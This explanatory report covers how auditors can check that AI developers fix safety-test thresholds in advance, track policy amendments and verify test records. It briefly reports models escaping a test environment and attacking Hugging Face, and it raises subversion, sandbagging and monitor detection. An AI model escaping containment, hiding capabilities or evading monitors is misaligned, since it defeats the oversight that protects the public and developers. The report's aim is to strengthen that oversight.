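A deposit allows the developer to keep sensitive details private. *What information should be shared with whom “before and during training”?* (2025) lists what companies could share, publicly or with trusted partners, before a frontier training run. The list includes the expected dates and computing power, the model's expected capability, and whether it will approach any risk threshold. The capability forecast would be especially useful to an auditor. If Larkfield predicted a score of 48 and set its cut-off at 50, the auditor would want to know how it chose 50.

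For a trusted timestamp, the developer sends a fingerprint of the document to an outside service, which adds the time from its own clock and signs both. Anyone can check the signature later, and the service never sees the document. The auditor has to trust the service unless the fingerprint is published in enough places. In 1995 a company called Surety began printing a fingerprint every week in the classified advertisements of the New York Times, so a forger would have had to change the copies in libraries to backdate a document.

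### How a hash commitment works

The fingerprints come from a hash function, a calculation that turns a document of any length into a short string. SHA-256, a common choice, always produces 256 bits, usually written as 64 characters. Changing one digit in the document produces a very different string, and nobody knows a practical way to find two documents with the same string.

Larkfield starts with its test plan, m, and generates a long random value, r. It writes r in front of m, applies the hash function H to the combined text, and publishes the result:

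c = H(r || m)

The two vertical bars mean "followed by". After the tests, Larkfield hands over r and m, and the auditor repeats the calculation. If the result matches c, the plan is the one Larkfield had when it published c. To change the cut-off from 50% to 60%, Larkfield would have to find a different r and m that give the same c. Even if it prepared both versions in advance, a brute-force search for a match would take about 2^128 attempts, far more than any computer could make.

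The random value r keeps the plan secret. Suppose Larkfield had left it out and hashed the sentence "Larkfield will add safeguards if the model solves at least N of the 100 tasks." A rival who guessed the wording could find N by hashing the sentence with every value from 0 to 100, which takes a computer a fraction of a second. A full plan is longer, but much of its text may be in Larkfield's public framework. With r included, the rival would also have to guess r, which has 2^256 possible values if it consists of 256 random bits.

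The rules should fix the length of r. Otherwise Larkfield could later move the boundary between r and m. If the combined text ended in "835% is the cut-off", Larkfield could claim that m began at the 5, making the cut-off 5%, or at the 3, making it 35%. Both versions would match c. Larkfield also has to keep r safe, because nobody can check the commitment without it.

Secrecy is worth this trouble when the plan contains tasks that could help an attacker, or that would be useless as a test if they got into training data. If the threshold is the only thing that would be kept secret, publishing it is better because critics can then respond to it.

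A valid commitment doesn't show that Larkfield actually used the plan to decide on the release. The company could commit to a strict plan, file it away and let the people in charge of the release work from another document. The auditor therefore needs to see that the testers had the plan and that the chief security officer's signed decision refers to it. A commitment also doesn't make a vague plan clear, so the ambiguity in Larkfield's 50% would remain.

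The other gap is that Larkfield may have made more than one commitment. It could prepare 101 plans, one for each whole-number cut-off from 0 to 100, publish a hash of each under a different name, and later reveal only the plan that suits the score. The hash the auditor calculates from that plan would still match the published one.

### One numbered entry for each model and risk

A public register can close most of the second gap. An outside body keeps a list that developers can add entries to but nobody can delete entries from. Larkfield gets one numbered entry for each combination of model and risk, such as entry 12 for cyberattacks by its next model. Its framework must state beforehand that only plans in the register count, so a plan Larkfield has timestamped privately has no standing, however early its date.

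Each log entry can include a hash of the one before it, so that deleting or altering an old entry breaks the chain. Outside parties can also keep copies to compare. Public logs of website security certificates work on a similar principle, which lets anyone check that a log's operator hasn't quietly changed its history.

Larkfield might still register one model under two names with different thresholds and later drop the entry with the inconvenient one. The register should therefore tie each entry to a training run, and the auditor should compare the number of entries with the number of large runs. Larkfield should also have to reveal every entry eventually, including those for models it never releases. If it fails to reveal one, the auditor should report that Larkfield has not shown what its threshold was. When Larkfield has a good reason to change a plan, it can add a numbered amendment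 and keep the original visible.

A register can't show whether a developer privately ran the test before registering its threshold. If Larkfield registers its threshold after training a model but before the official test, someone may already have tried the tasks on that model. For a new model, registering the threshold before training avoids this problem. If training has already begun, the auditor can withhold some of the tasks until the threshold is registered.

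### What registration did for clinical trials

Medicine has long used pre-registration, which means recording the metric, cut-off and analysis with an outside party before seeing the results. Since 2005, leading medical journals have required researchers to register a clinical trial before enrolling the first patient if they want to publish it. Drug companies, like AI developers, often design, pay for and report the tests of their own products.

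*Likelihood of Null Effects of Large NHLBI Clinical Trials Has Increased over Time* (Kaplan and Irvin, 2015) covers the large trials of drugs and dietary supplements for heart disease that the US National Heart, Lung, and Blood Institute funded between 1970 and 2012. Each trial cost more than $500,000 a year. Of the 30 trials published before 2000, 17 (57%) showed a significant benefit on their primary outcome, the main result they were designed to measure. Of the 25 published from 2000 onwards, only two (8%) did. Researchers had pre-registered all the later trials and none of the earlier ones.

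Because this compares two periods, registration may not have caused the whole change. Kaplan and Irvin found that the share of trials using a placebo had not changed, and that industry sponsorship did not explain the results. But ordinary care for heart patients also improved over those decades, which left less room for a new drug to help. One sign that registration contributed is that 12 of the 25 later trials found a significant benefit on some cardiovascular measure other than the primary outcome. Researchers could have reported those 12 trials as successes if they had been free to choose their main measure afterwards.

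Registration is much less effective when nobody compares the published results with the plan. For the COMPare project, Goldacre and colleagues (2019) checked every trial that five leading medical journals published over about six weeks in late 2015. All five journals had endorsed reporting standards that require authors to declare changes to their outcomes. Of 67 trials, 58 (87%) had discrepancies serious enough for the team to write a letter of correction. On average, the trials correctly reported 76% of their planned primary outcomes and 55% of their secondary ones, and each added about five undeclared outcomes. The journals published only 23 of the 58 letters, with a median delay of 99 days.

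An AI register could easily have the same problem. When a model is released, someone has to compare its register entry with the announcement, and they need somewhere to publish any differences without the developer or the register being able to block them.

A drug company usually has a reason to run its trial well, because it wants to find an effect and a careless trial tends to miss one. An AI developer testing for dangerous abilities, by contrast, would usually prefer to find nothing, which careless testing makes more likely. Pre-registration stops Larkfield from choosing a favourable metric afterwards, but Larkfield could still test carelessly if its plan allowed it. The auditor therefore has to judge whether the plan includes enough tools, attempts and computing budget to detect dangerous abilities.

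Clinical trials are also much harder to try out in advance than AI safety tests, because enrolling patients involves hospitals and ethics committees, while one engineer can run a set of hacking tasks overnight. Registering a threshold early is therefore more important for AI than for medicine, and harder to enforce.

### Proposals for AI, and the worry about stale tests

In 2023, the UK government's *Emerging processes for frontier AI safety* set out practices for companies, including "pre-specifying risk thresholds". Companies would commit to particular protections at each threshold and be ready to pause if those protections were missing. However, a company could keep its thresholds and commitments entirely in its own files. More recent proposals include other parts of what a full registration would need.

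*Declare and Justify* (Barnett and Thiergart, 2024) proposes that regulators make developers list the assumptions behind their tests and defend them to outside experts. Two such assumptions are that a model which fails the test tasks would also fail at the real attack, and that the testers have drawn out everything the model can do. The paper does not propose pre-registration as such, but its list would fit well in a register entry. If Larkfield had declared in advance that its 100 tasks were a fair measure of real attacks, it could not easily dismiss a high score by calling the tasks unrealistic.

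*Building the Ethical AI Framework of the Future* (Catapang, 2026) proposes numerical gates at each stage of a model's life. It includes a pre-registered protocol for testing whether this system of gates works, with success criteria set in advance to rule out "post-hoc threshold tuning". A developer using the gates would still have to register the cut-offs for each model.

An assessment now under way at OpenAI has some features of registration. In November 2026 the company signed agreements with four outside assessors. One of them, Apollo Research, announced the claims it would assess before starting its four months of work. *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, by thezvi, reproduces the four claims. One is that models have not attempted subversion during internal use, which implies a cut-off of zero. Another is that the reasoning behind subversion "would be detectable", which leaves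 open how often a monitor would have to catch it. Apollo can't now replace these claims with easier ones without readers noticing, but it can still decide what counts as detectable.

The main objection to fixing tests in advance is that they go out of date quickly. For example, GPT-5.3-Codex never completed a simulated network attack that Mythos Preview, announced two months later, often completed. Within months, a test could go from being too hard to tell models apart to being nearly too easy. Tasks also leak into training data, and attackers find better tools. OpenAI expects its guidelines for training to change as it learns more. A developer that sticks to an old plan might release a dangerous model because it passed an outdated test.

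Registering a separate plan for each model largely solves this problem, since no plan has to last longer than one release. If a particular tool might become outdated before the test, the plan can specify a procedure for choosing one instead. For example, Larkfield could commit to using the best publicly available attack software on the day of the test, as chosen by the auditor, rather than naming a product months ahead.

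A simple rule for anything the plan doesn't cover would be that late test results can block a release but can't clear one. Suppose the model solves 46 of the 100 tasks as planned, and a new tool then raises its score to 58. Larkfield would have to add the safeguards. It would also have to add them if the model had solved 58 as planned and then scored 46 on a newer set of tasks.

The drawback is that Larkfield would have little reason to run extra tests, since they could only count against it. The plan should therefore require Larkfield to run them, or give the auditor enough access to the model to do so.

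## Amendments, exceptions and thresholds changed near a release

A register entry fixes the test plan for one model, but the developer can still rewrite the framework that the plan implements. Larkfield could register a cut-off of 50% in January, amend its framework in June to accept any result below 60%, and announce that its model complies. The January entry would still be genuine, but the release decision would no longer depend on it. The auditor therefore has to establish which version of the framework applied on the day of the decision, how it differed from earlier versions, and who changed it and why.

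### Rebuilding the version history

An auditor can start with the developer's own archive. Anthropic (2026) lists the versions of its Responsible Scaling Policy with the date each took effect. For versions 2.2, 3.1, 3.2 and 3.3, it also links to a redline, a copy with the changes marked. It has no redlines for versions 2.0, 2.1 and 3.0, which changed more, so an auditor would have to compare those texts line by line.

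The comparison is useful because summaries leave out changes. Anthropic's first policy, from 2023, grouped its protections into AI Safety Levels (ASLs), and the company promised to define ASL-4 by the time its models reached ASL-3, according to Obsolete's *Anthropic is Quietly Backpedalling on its Safety Commitments*. In March 2025, version 2.1 dropped the commitment to define each level's tests ahead of time. Anthropic's web page describes that version as "minor updates" and does not mention the dropped commitment. The change is listed in the changelog at the back of the current policy, where Anthropic explains that capability thresholds don't naturally come in discrete levels. Anthropic promised instead to reconsider all its thresholds whenever it upgraded its safeguards. Obsolete's charge of quiet backpedalling therefore fits the web page better than the changelog.

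Copies held by outsiders help show whether an archive is complete. ConductAtlas' *Change record* (2026), from a service that tracks companies' policies, lists a small edit to OpenAI's Frontier Governance Framework dated 26 August 2026. The edit added a link to an article about the Hugging Face incident, which OpenAI had disclosed in July. In that incident, models under test broke out of an isolated environment and attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. The added link changed no commitment, and the service rated the edit low in severity. Such records give the auditor an independent date, but a tracker that follows a web page can miss a new PDF behind an unchanged link.

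The auditor also has to identify which document changed. OpenAI uses the *Frontier Governance Framework* to explain how it complies with laws in California and the European Union, and the Preparedness Framework to define its own approach. The two may define catastrophic risk differently. Anthropic also addresses statutory definitions in separate documents. The auditor should keep a separate history of changes for each document and record which ones the developer cited when it approved the release.

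To check compliance, an auditor needs the version in force when the developer made its decision, but to check whether the threshold was fixed in advance, the auditor needs the version in force before anyone saw results. An amendment made between those two dates matters most. OpenAI was already rewriting the Preparedness Framework when it announced on 1 September, in *Path to Astra*, that Astra had reached the Critical cyber level under the existing version. It did not wait for a new version that might have led to a different answer.

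### Classifying each change

Developers usually label their own amendments and tend to choose mild labels, so comparing what each version permits is more reliable. An amendment is a loosening if it permits something the old text forbade, and a tightening if it forbids something the old text permitted. A clarification doesn't change what an informed reader would have understood the old text to permit. An exception leaves the text unchanged but lets the developer depart from it for one model or a limited time.

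One amendment can tighten, loosen and clarify a policy at once, so the auditor should classify each change separately. Version 3.4 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), effective from 8 July, tightens the policy by requiring the company to disclose when it has redacted its public risk reports, although Anthropic says its previous report already met the new rule. The same version loosens the policy by letting Anthropic show the fully unredacted report to as few as 200 employees, where previously all staff with regular clearance had to receive it. Anthropic says some of the material is too sensitive to share so widely in a growing company. The version also confirms that several outside reviewers may divide a report between them, which Anthropic calls a clarification.

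Next, the auditor applies both the old and the new version to the release's results. If the outcome is the same, the amendment made no difference to that release, even if its timing was suspicious. If the model passes only under the new version, the auditor should report this.

Some changes can be classed as either clarifications or loosenings, depending on what the auditor compares them with. When Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.7 in April 2026, it declined to read its upper biological threshold literally. On 26 May, it reworded the threshold in version 3.3 "to better track the threat model of concern". Under the current wording, a model reaches the threshold if a well-resourced team could use the model in place of one of a few hundred world-leading specialists to develop and deploy a new weapon. This clarifies what Anthropic says it meant, but it loosens the text in force in April, under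 which significant help with novel weapons was enough. The auditor should go by the text and class the change as a loosening, while noting that Anthropic had openly described the mismatch before it changed the wording.

A developer's interpretation of an ambiguous clause can have the same effect as an amendment. In the February dispute over GPT-5.3-Codex, OpenAI treated long-range autonomy as a condition for certain safeguards. Fortune observed in July that the models in the Hugging Face incident reportedly operated independently for days, which would seem to satisfy that condition. An auditor should log and date each interpretation and hold the developer to it, even if it later becomes inconvenient.

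### Approvals and reasons

For every loosening or exception, the auditor should ask for the following records.

| Record | What it can show |
|---|---|
| Drafts, with the proposer's name | Whether the idea came from safety staff or from the people planning the release |
| Dated approval | Whether the right people approved the change before anyone relied on it |
| List of people who had seen test results | Whether the authors knew which wording the model would pass |
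| Assessment under the old wording | Whether the change altered the decision |
| Written reason, with evidence | Whether the developer had learned something or only missed a target |

Under Anthropic's current rules, the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, who is responsible for implementing the policy, propose amendments. The board approves them after consulting the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body that appoints some of the company's directors but cannot veto amendments. Anthropic must publish a new version by the day it takes effect and record the changes, but no minimum time has to pass between approval and use. The Responsible Scaling Officer also interprets the policy, so an auditor should request those interpretations along with the amendments.

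An approval shows only that the developer followed its procedure, since a board can properly approve a bad change. To judge the reason for a change, an auditor could borrow a standard that Anthropic sets for its Frontier Safety Roadmap, a list of public goals for its safety work. The company says it will try not to revise these goals "in a less ambitious direction simply because we are unable to achieve them", but it doesn't apply this standard to the policy as a whole.

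### Anthropic's amendments

When Anthropic replaced its first policy in October 2024, it disclosed four ways in which it had fallen short of the old one. It had finished one round of tests three days late, and the new policy extended the interval between tests from three months to six. Anthropic said the shorter interval had led it to test frequently at the expense of testing thoroughly. In one area, it had not designed its tests to establish the required sixfold buffer between the tested model and the threshold. The new policy dropped that figure because, Anthropic said, the science could not yet support a precise margin.

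Some other tests had lacked basic elicitation techniques, such as taking the best of several answers, and Anthropic began tracking such gaps. In the remaining case, Anthropic had substituted new test tasks without updating the policy, which was ambiguous about whether it had to. The company judged the risk minimal in all four cases, and it deserves credit for its candour. But it dealt with two of them by relaxing the rule, so a later reviewer who read only the new version would have seen nothing wrong.

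More important to an auditor, the same update dropped the first policy's reliance on evaluations specified in advance. Version 2.0 instead required Anthropic to argue that a model was sufficiently far from a capability threshold. Anthropic explained that predefined tests might miss new risks or be too strict, and that its best tests changed too often for the board to approve them beforehand. Those are sound reasons to update tests between models, but they don't explain why Anthropic could not set the tests shortly before each model.

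On 14 May 2025, Anthropic narrowed its ASL-3 security standard, which covers protection against theft of a model's weights. Eight days later it released Claude Opus 4, the first model it launched under that standard. The standard had previously excluded only "highly sophisticated state-compromised insiders", meaning employees working under a government's influence. Version 2.2 excluded all sophisticated insiders and all state-compromised ones. Anthropic recorded the change in its changelog and described it on its web page as a minor revision to a footnote.

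Anthropic's reason was that its main biological threat model involved many people gaining access to an unguarded model. It considered this more likely through a universal jailbreak, a method of getting round a model's protections on almost any request, than through theft. It also argued that few employees could steal the weights, so excluding them would not significantly affect the risk. An adequacy reviewer might reply that a single thief could publish the weights, giving many people the same access.

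None of this shows that Anthropic would have failed the March version of the standard. In *Activating ASL3 protections*, the company wrote that it had decided to use the standard as a precaution, before it was sure the model needed it. The auditor would have to find out when Anthropic made that decision, because if it was before 14 May, the company adopted one standard for the model and then narrowed it before release. A security assessment against the March wording would show whether the change made any practical difference.

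### The pause commitment that Anthropic dropped

Version 3.0, which took effect on 24 February 2026, was a much larger change. In version 2.2 of its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025), Anthropic still described the policy as a public commitment not to train or deploy potentially catastrophic models without adequate safeguards. According to GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, the first version had included a promise to pause if the company could not put those safeguards in place in time. In version 3.0, Anthropic separates its own plans from its recommendations for the whole industry, and says it cannot commit to following the recommendations unilaterally.

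Anthropic gave a collective action problem as its reason. It argued that if one developer pauses while others continue with weak protections, the least careful companies will set the pace and the careful one will lose its ability to do safety research. Anthropic acknowledged that this had not yet happened but considered it likely enough to prepare for.

Anthropic still promises to delay development of models that have crossed its threshold for automating AI research in two circumstances. The first is when Anthropic has a clear lead and no competitor is about to develop a comparable model. The second is when there is strong evidence that every competitor about to develop one can make a strong case for safety. Anthropic would then delay until its protections matched theirs. It says it will often lack the information to know whether either circumstance applies. An auditor could check whether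 Anthropic had considered the question, but would struggle to show that its answer was wrong.

Anthropic made the change as its models were approaching one of the old thresholds. On 10 February, two weeks before version 3.0, it had concluded that Claude Opus 4.6 did not reach AI R&D-4, its threshold for a model that can fully automate entry-level AI research. It said that ruling this out was "becoming increasingly difficult". The current policy has no threshold at that level. Under it, Anthropic instead assesses whether models could replace all of its research scientists and engineers at competitive cost, or whether automation has dramatically accelerated AI progress. A separate category for misaligned systems in high-stakes settings covers some of the same danger, and Anthropic had already begun publishing reports on the risk of sabotage by its models.

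Anthropic has since reworded the acceleration test twice. Version 3.0 referred to compressing two years of progress into one, which could be read as doubling researchers' productivity. In April, Anthropic clarified in version 3.1 that it meant overall progress in AI capabilities. In July, it clarified in version 3.4 that progress must be double the fastest sustained rate achieved without much help from AI, rather than double what the rate would now be without AI tools. Suppose the earlier record was 10 units a year, and progress would now have slowed to 4 without AI tools but reaches 12 with them. The model has not reached the threshold, even though the tools have tripled the pace, because 12 is less than double 10.

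Anthropic's reason is that only an accelerating trend matches the runaway improvement it is worried about, and it admits that the threshold "has proven difficult to operationalize". The explanation is plausible, but an auditor checking whether this threshold had been fixed in advance would first have to ask which of three wordings Anthropic meant.

### Rivals, incidents and OpenAI's rules

In April 2025, OpenAI added an exception to its framework that lets it adjust its requirements if another developer releases a high-risk model without comparable safeguards, provided that overall risk does not increase (The Decoder, *OpenAI updates risk framework to assess advanced AI capabilities*). OpenAI said in *Updating our Preparedness Framework* that it would first confirm that the risk had changed and would publicly acknowledge any adjustment.

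An auditor can easily check for a public acknowledgement. The condition about overall risk is harder to check, because once a rival has released a dangerous model, almost any later release can seem to add little risk. Anthropic addresses this by requiring both its board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust to approve the risk report if a decision to go ahead depends heavily on comparisons with the risk from other companies' models.

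OpenAI tightened its rules after the Hugging Face incident. It had previously monitored internal deployments and its main reinforcement learning runs, but not every run in which a model used tools. In *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), the company said it now required monitoring of all reinforcement learning and evaluations with tools for models at least as capable as its Sol model. If a monitor flags a likely breach of a critical security boundary, OpenAI expects staff to pause the activity unless they establish within 30 minutes that it is a false alarm.

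OpenAI attributed the measures to the incident, early evidence about Astra's cyber capabilities, and rapid progress in its research. It told reporters that they were part of a broader tightening and not simply a reaction to the breach, according to Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026). However, the breach had exposed a gap in monitoring. OpenAI had not monitored the model that escaped because it underestimated what the model could do, as its chief scientist acknowledged in The Next Web's *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*.

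The Next Web concluded that the only number anyone could hold OpenAI to was 20%, the extra computing power that monitoring uses. That figure is an estimate, and OpenAI says the amount varies considerably. The 30-minute limit is closer to a rule, and an auditor could check it against the alert logs.

With these changes, OpenAI tightened its working practices before it had rewritten the framework. OpenAI attributes the rewrite to models nearing its old thresholds. The new text could raise those thresholds as well as add protections, so an auditor has to classify each clause, even if the emergency measures were sensible. OpenAI has said it intends to involve outside organisations. The Next Web also reports that in July OpenAI dissolved the team that owned the framework, so the auditor would need to find out who now keeps the framework's drafts and proposes amendments.

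### Lawful changes that defeat the claim

California's Transparency in Frontier AI Act allows all this revision. It requires large developers to review their frameworks at least once a year and, if they make a material modification, to publish the modified framework and a justification within 30 days. They don't have to give advance notice or get anyone's consent. The act does not define "material", so a developer could decide that an amended footnote is not material. The New York and Illinois acts also require developers to publish material changes, with a justification, within 30 days.

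Suppose Larkfield's new model solves 56 of the 100 tasks in May. On 1 June the company raises its cut-off from 50% to 60% because improved network defences now block several of the attacks in the test. It releases the model on 10 June and publishes the new framework, including the reason for the change, on 1 July. Larkfield has met the 30-day deadline and complied with its framework as it stood on the day of release, but the public learned of the new cut-off three weeks after the model came out. Publishing the change on 1 June would have been more open, but the cut-off would still not have been set in advance, because Larkfield had already seen the score.

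Larkfield may have a good reason for changing the cut-off. The auditor can report that the developer followed the amendment rule, that the model exceeded the cut-off in force when Larkfield tested it, and that Larkfield made the change after the result.

Separate documents may weaken the statutory rule further. OpenAI publishes its Frontier Governance Framework to meet legal requirements and describes it as applying relevant parts of the Preparedness Framework. If OpenAI changed a part of the Preparedness Framework that the legal document doesn't use, it might not be legally required to publish and justify the change.

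### Should developers be free to revise?

Holden Karnofsky makes the best-known case for early commitments that developers can revise, in *If-Then Commitments for AI Risk Reduction* (2024), written for the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace. In an if-then commitment, a developer promises specific protections if a model reaches a certain capability. Karnofsky argues that developers should make these promises while their understanding is still rough and improve them with experience, because dangerous models might arrive before any commitments are made if developers wait for a mature science of AI risk. He later joined Anthropic, where his wife is president.

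Anthropic's record offers some support for letting developers revise their thresholds. Its first policy required stronger safeguards for models able to replicate and adapt on their own, a threshold it set while still learning about the threat. A year later it concluded that those capabilities, at the level it had chosen, did not justify ASL-3 protections, and it changed the threshold to trigger further testing instead. A permanent rule would have forced it to spend effort protecting against the wrong thing. Anthropic also considers the policy's effect on internal priorities a success, because a public goal pushed several teams to do work that commercial pressure might have crowded out.

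The opposing case is that if a company can withdraw a promise whenever it becomes hard to keep, the promise only commits the company to what it would have done anyway. Other people also rely on these promises. According to GovAI, such frameworks have served as a foundation for regulation in California, New York and the European Union, so a retreat by one company can affect what people expect of the rest. Every developer can also make Anthropic's argument about competitors. If each relaxes its limits because the others might, no limit will constrain any of them, even if every company would have preferred to keep its own.

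Karnofsky's argument justifies changing thresholds as knowledge improves, but a developer can wait until its next model to apply the change, as it can with a registered test plan. Competition is a harder problem, because a rival may release a dangerous model at any moment. Anthropic may be right that an honest statement of what it will do is better than a promise it expects to break, but a compliance review can't find a breach where a developer has made no commitment.

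### Limiting late changes

One remedy is a waiting period before a loosened threshold takes effect. A fixed number of days is easy to check, but developers can plan around it. If the period is 90 days and a training run takes six months, Larkfield can wait for an early score, loosen the threshold and still release on schedule. It would be safer to apply a loosened threshold only to models whose training begins after the developer publishes it. That would delay fixing genuine mistakes, and it works poorly for developers that update the same model continuously.

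Dual reporting is a less burdensome option, in which the developer states whether the model would pass under both the old and the new version, and the auditor checks both answers. In May 2025, for example, Anthropic could have reported whether its security met the March standard as well as the narrower one. Dual reporting doesn't prevent a release, but it discloses any failure under the old version. It becomes difficult after a complete rewrite, such as Anthropic's version 3.0, if the developer no longer runs the tests that the old version depended on. The old thresholds should therefore stay in the test plan for at least one more model.

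Outside approval can prevent a release if the approving body is independent and understands the tests. Since version 3.2, Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust has been able to approve the company's choice of outside reviewers, but it is still only consulted on amendments. Giving it a veto over amendments that loosen the rules would be a modest step, though the trust is part of Anthropic's own governance and could not replace a regulator. A regulator would be more independent but might take months to decide, and a developer could later use its approval to deflect blame.

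Dual reporting takes little enough effort to require for every loosening. Outside approval is better reserved for cases where a developer wants a loosening to apply before its next training run. None of these restrictions should delay a tightening, which can be urgent. OpenAI, for example, needed to strengthen its monitoring within weeks of the Hugging Face incident. But if a developer puts an urgent safeguard and a higher cut-off in the same amendment, only the safeguard should take effect immediately.

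Under these rules, Larkfield would report that its model scored 56%, above the old cut-off of 50% but below the new one of 60%. It would have to add the extra safeguards before releasing that model, unless the outside body agreed otherwise. It could use the 60% cut-off for its next model.

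## Checking that the developer's test records are genuine and complete

Suppose Larkfield kept its cut-off at 50% and now reports that its new model solved 46 of the 100 tasks. The register shows that the company fixed the cut-off before training, and the framework hasn't changed since. But the auditor's only evidence for the score is Larkfield's own report. Someone may have altered the results, or the company may have run the test several times and reported the lowest score. How confidently an auditor can rule this out depends mostly on how much time and access they have.

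### Four levels of assurance

An assurance level is a stated degree of confidence in an audit's conclusion, based on the auditors' access and methods. Brundage and colleagues propose four AI Assurance Levels (AALs). At the lower two, auditors look for errors and carelessness and assume the company isn't actively deceiving them. At the upper two, they also try to rule out deception. The costs and dates in the table are rough estimates from January 2026, and the dates for AAL-3 and AAL-4 depend on large investments in new methods.

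| | AAL-1 (limited) | AAL-2 (moderate) | AAL-3 (high) | AAL-4 (very high) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Duration | Weeks to a few months | Several months or more | Several years | Continuous |
| Cost | $300,000 to $600,000 | $1 million or more | Several million dollars a year | Several million dollars a year |
| Access | Queries to several versions of the model; a few internal documents | Part of the model's internals; samples of logs; computing and decision records | All models, training data and decisions | Also tamper-evident logs and short-notice visits to facilities |
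| Methods | Private tests; interviews with key staff | Rerunning some of the company's tests; interviews across departments | Constant monitoring of models and computing use | Checks on the chips; several independent teams; unannounced inspections |
| Can detect | Dangers that standard tests reveal; glaring gaps in documents | Negligence; cherry-picked results; gaps between policy and practice | Most concealment; large undisclosed training runs | Deliberate deception, including fairly small hidden runs |
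| Can miss | Abilities that need skilled elicitation; any intentional concealment | Anything outside the sample; undisclosed training runs; sophisticated fraud | Tampering with the monitoring itself; collusion; compromised chips | Entirely new ways of cheating |
| Readiness | Available | Early to mid-2026 | Possibly early 2027 | Possibly late 2027 |

Brundage and colleagues recommend AAL-1 as a minimum for frontier AI and AAL-2 as a near-term goal for the most advanced developers.

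AAL-1 is more than enough to establish that Larkfield had a threshold. Establishing that the threshold came before any testing is harder, because a register entry can't show whether someone had already tried the tasks on the model. An AAL-2 audit might find an early trial that nobody had tried to hide, but finding a hidden one would take AAL-3 or AAL-4.

The claim that Larkfield met its threshold belongs at AAL-2. In Brundage and colleagues' example of an AAL-2 conclusion, an auditor reproduces the company's capability tests and confirms that "the release gate was followed for this deployment". A release gate is a condition a model must meet before release, such as Larkfield's 50% cut-off. Their AAL-1 example is that three weeks of testing found no evidence that a system could reliably help with novel cyberattacks. That conclusion is about the model and doesn't establish whether the company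 followed its own rule.

### From the score back to the logs

The auditor can start with the published score of 46 and work backwards. The score is based on a table of results with one line per task, and each line is based on a log of the attempt. The log should show the commands the model issued, the target machine's replies, the time and the model version. The auditor marks the attempt again from the log and compares the verdict with Larkfield's.

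The auditor should also count the attempts. The plan allows one scored attempt at each of the 100 tasks, so if there are logs for 112 attempts, Larkfield has to explain the extra 12. As with faulty tasks, Larkfield can discard crashed attempts only under a rule it wrote beforehand, and the auditor checks that it applied the rule to successes as well as failures.

A false score is easier to catch than a false log. If someone changed "solved" to "failed" in the results table but left the log alone, the auditor can find the change by scoring the attempt again from the log. If they also rewrote the log, the auditor has to compare it with records that other systems made at the time, such as the target machine's own log.

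A large testing programme produces more logs than anyone can read, so the auditor takes a sample. Suppose someone altered 2% of the records, and the auditor recognises an altered record on reading it. Each record drawn at random has a 98% chance of being genuine, so the chance that 100 of them are all genuine is 0.98^100, or about 13%. The chance of finding at least one altered record is therefore

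1 − 0.98^100 ≈ 87%.

A sample of 149 raises the chance to 95%, and a sample of 228 raises it to 99%. These figures hardly depend on the archive's size, as long as the archive is much larger than the sample.

A developer can get below a cut-off by altering far fewer than 2% of its records. Suppose Larkfield's model solved 52 tasks, and someone at the company changed six of those records from success to failure. If the archive holds 10,000 records from all the company's tests, the six altered records make up 0.06% of it, and a random sample of 100 has only about a 6% chance of including at least one of them.

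The auditor should therefore concentrate on the records that decide the outcome. Drawing 20 records from the 100 cyber tasks gives a 75% chance of finding an altered one. Drawing the 20 from the 54 reported failures raises the chance to 95%, because anyone cheating here would have recorded a success as a failure. Reading all 54 would be better still, and is a reasonable amount of work for a score this close to the cut-off.

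These figures don't hold if Larkfield picks the sample. Larkfield should first hand over an index of every log with a fingerprint of each file, so that it can't rewrite a log unnoticed after learning that the log is in the sample. The auditor then draws the sample at random and asks for the files within hours.

### Running the tests again

The auditor can also repeat the test. *Third-Party Assessments* (2025), a report by the Frontier Model Forum, the developers' industry body, calls this replication testing. Assessors usually concentrate on results that are surprising, critical to safety or close to a threshold, such as a score of 46 against a cut-off of 50. According to the Forum, reruns often expose mistakes in the original test, biased scoring or a model's sensitivity to small changes in the prompt.

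To rerun the test, the auditor needs the exact prompts, the scoring rules and almost the same version of the model, which the Forum says are often difficult to get. Even with all of these, the rerun probably won't produce exactly 46, because a model can solve a task on one attempt and fail it on the next. The difference between two honest runs of 100 tasks has a standard deviation of at most about seven tasks. A rerun score of 51 would therefore not suggest falsification, although it would cast doubt on whether the model's true success rate is below 50%. A score of 66 would need an explanation, because chance alone would rarely produce such a large difference.

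Comparing individual tasks reveals more than comparing totals. The auditor could take the tasks that Larkfield recorded as failures and run each one ten times. If the model solves one of them every time, Larkfield may have been unlucky in May, but six such tasks would be hard to explain by luck.

A rerun repeats any weakness in Larkfield's tasks, so auditors bring private tests that the developer has never seen. Suppose Larkfield's previous model scored 44 on both the company's tasks and the auditor's. If the new model scores 46 on Larkfield's tasks and 63 on the auditor's, something is holding down the score on Larkfield's. The company may have given the model poor tools, or the model may have learned to fail on tasks it recognises.

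An auditor's tests are only useful while they stay private. Brundage and colleagues want companies to promise not to look at, keep or train on an auditor's test material without consent. They also suggest that auditors add distinctive marker text to the tests, which could later help show whether a model had trained on the tests.

### Runs that are missing from the list

Suppose Larkfield ran the full test three times in May. The model scored 53, then 51, then 46, and the company gave the auditor only the records of the last run. Those records are all genuine, so a sample of 100 has no chance of including an altered one. Reading all the records wouldn't reveal the other two runs either, and a rerun that scored 50 would look normal.

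To find missing test records, the auditor needs a second list, preferably one that somebody else made for another purpose. Financial auditors look for debts missing from a company's accounts in the same way, by checking whether each supplier's invoice and each later payment appears there.

An AI company's computing records can provide the second list, because every test has to run on chips. Job-scheduling software typically records who started each job, when, how many chips it used, and for how long. Suppose one full run of Larkfield's test takes 400 chip-hours. The company declares one official run and one rehearsal, which makes 800 chip-hours, but the scheduler's records show that the test team used 1,600 in May, which leaves enough for two more full runs.

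That helps the auditor decide which jobs to open and which questions to ask, but it doesn't prove that the developer hid tests, because engineers also use chips to fix bugs and restart crashed jobs. Schedulers also usually number their jobs in sequence, so the auditor should ask the developer to explain any gaps.

The comparison has to be this detailed. If Larkfield uses 10 million chip-hours a month, the missing 800 are 0.008% of the total, and nobody would notice them in the company's overall figures.

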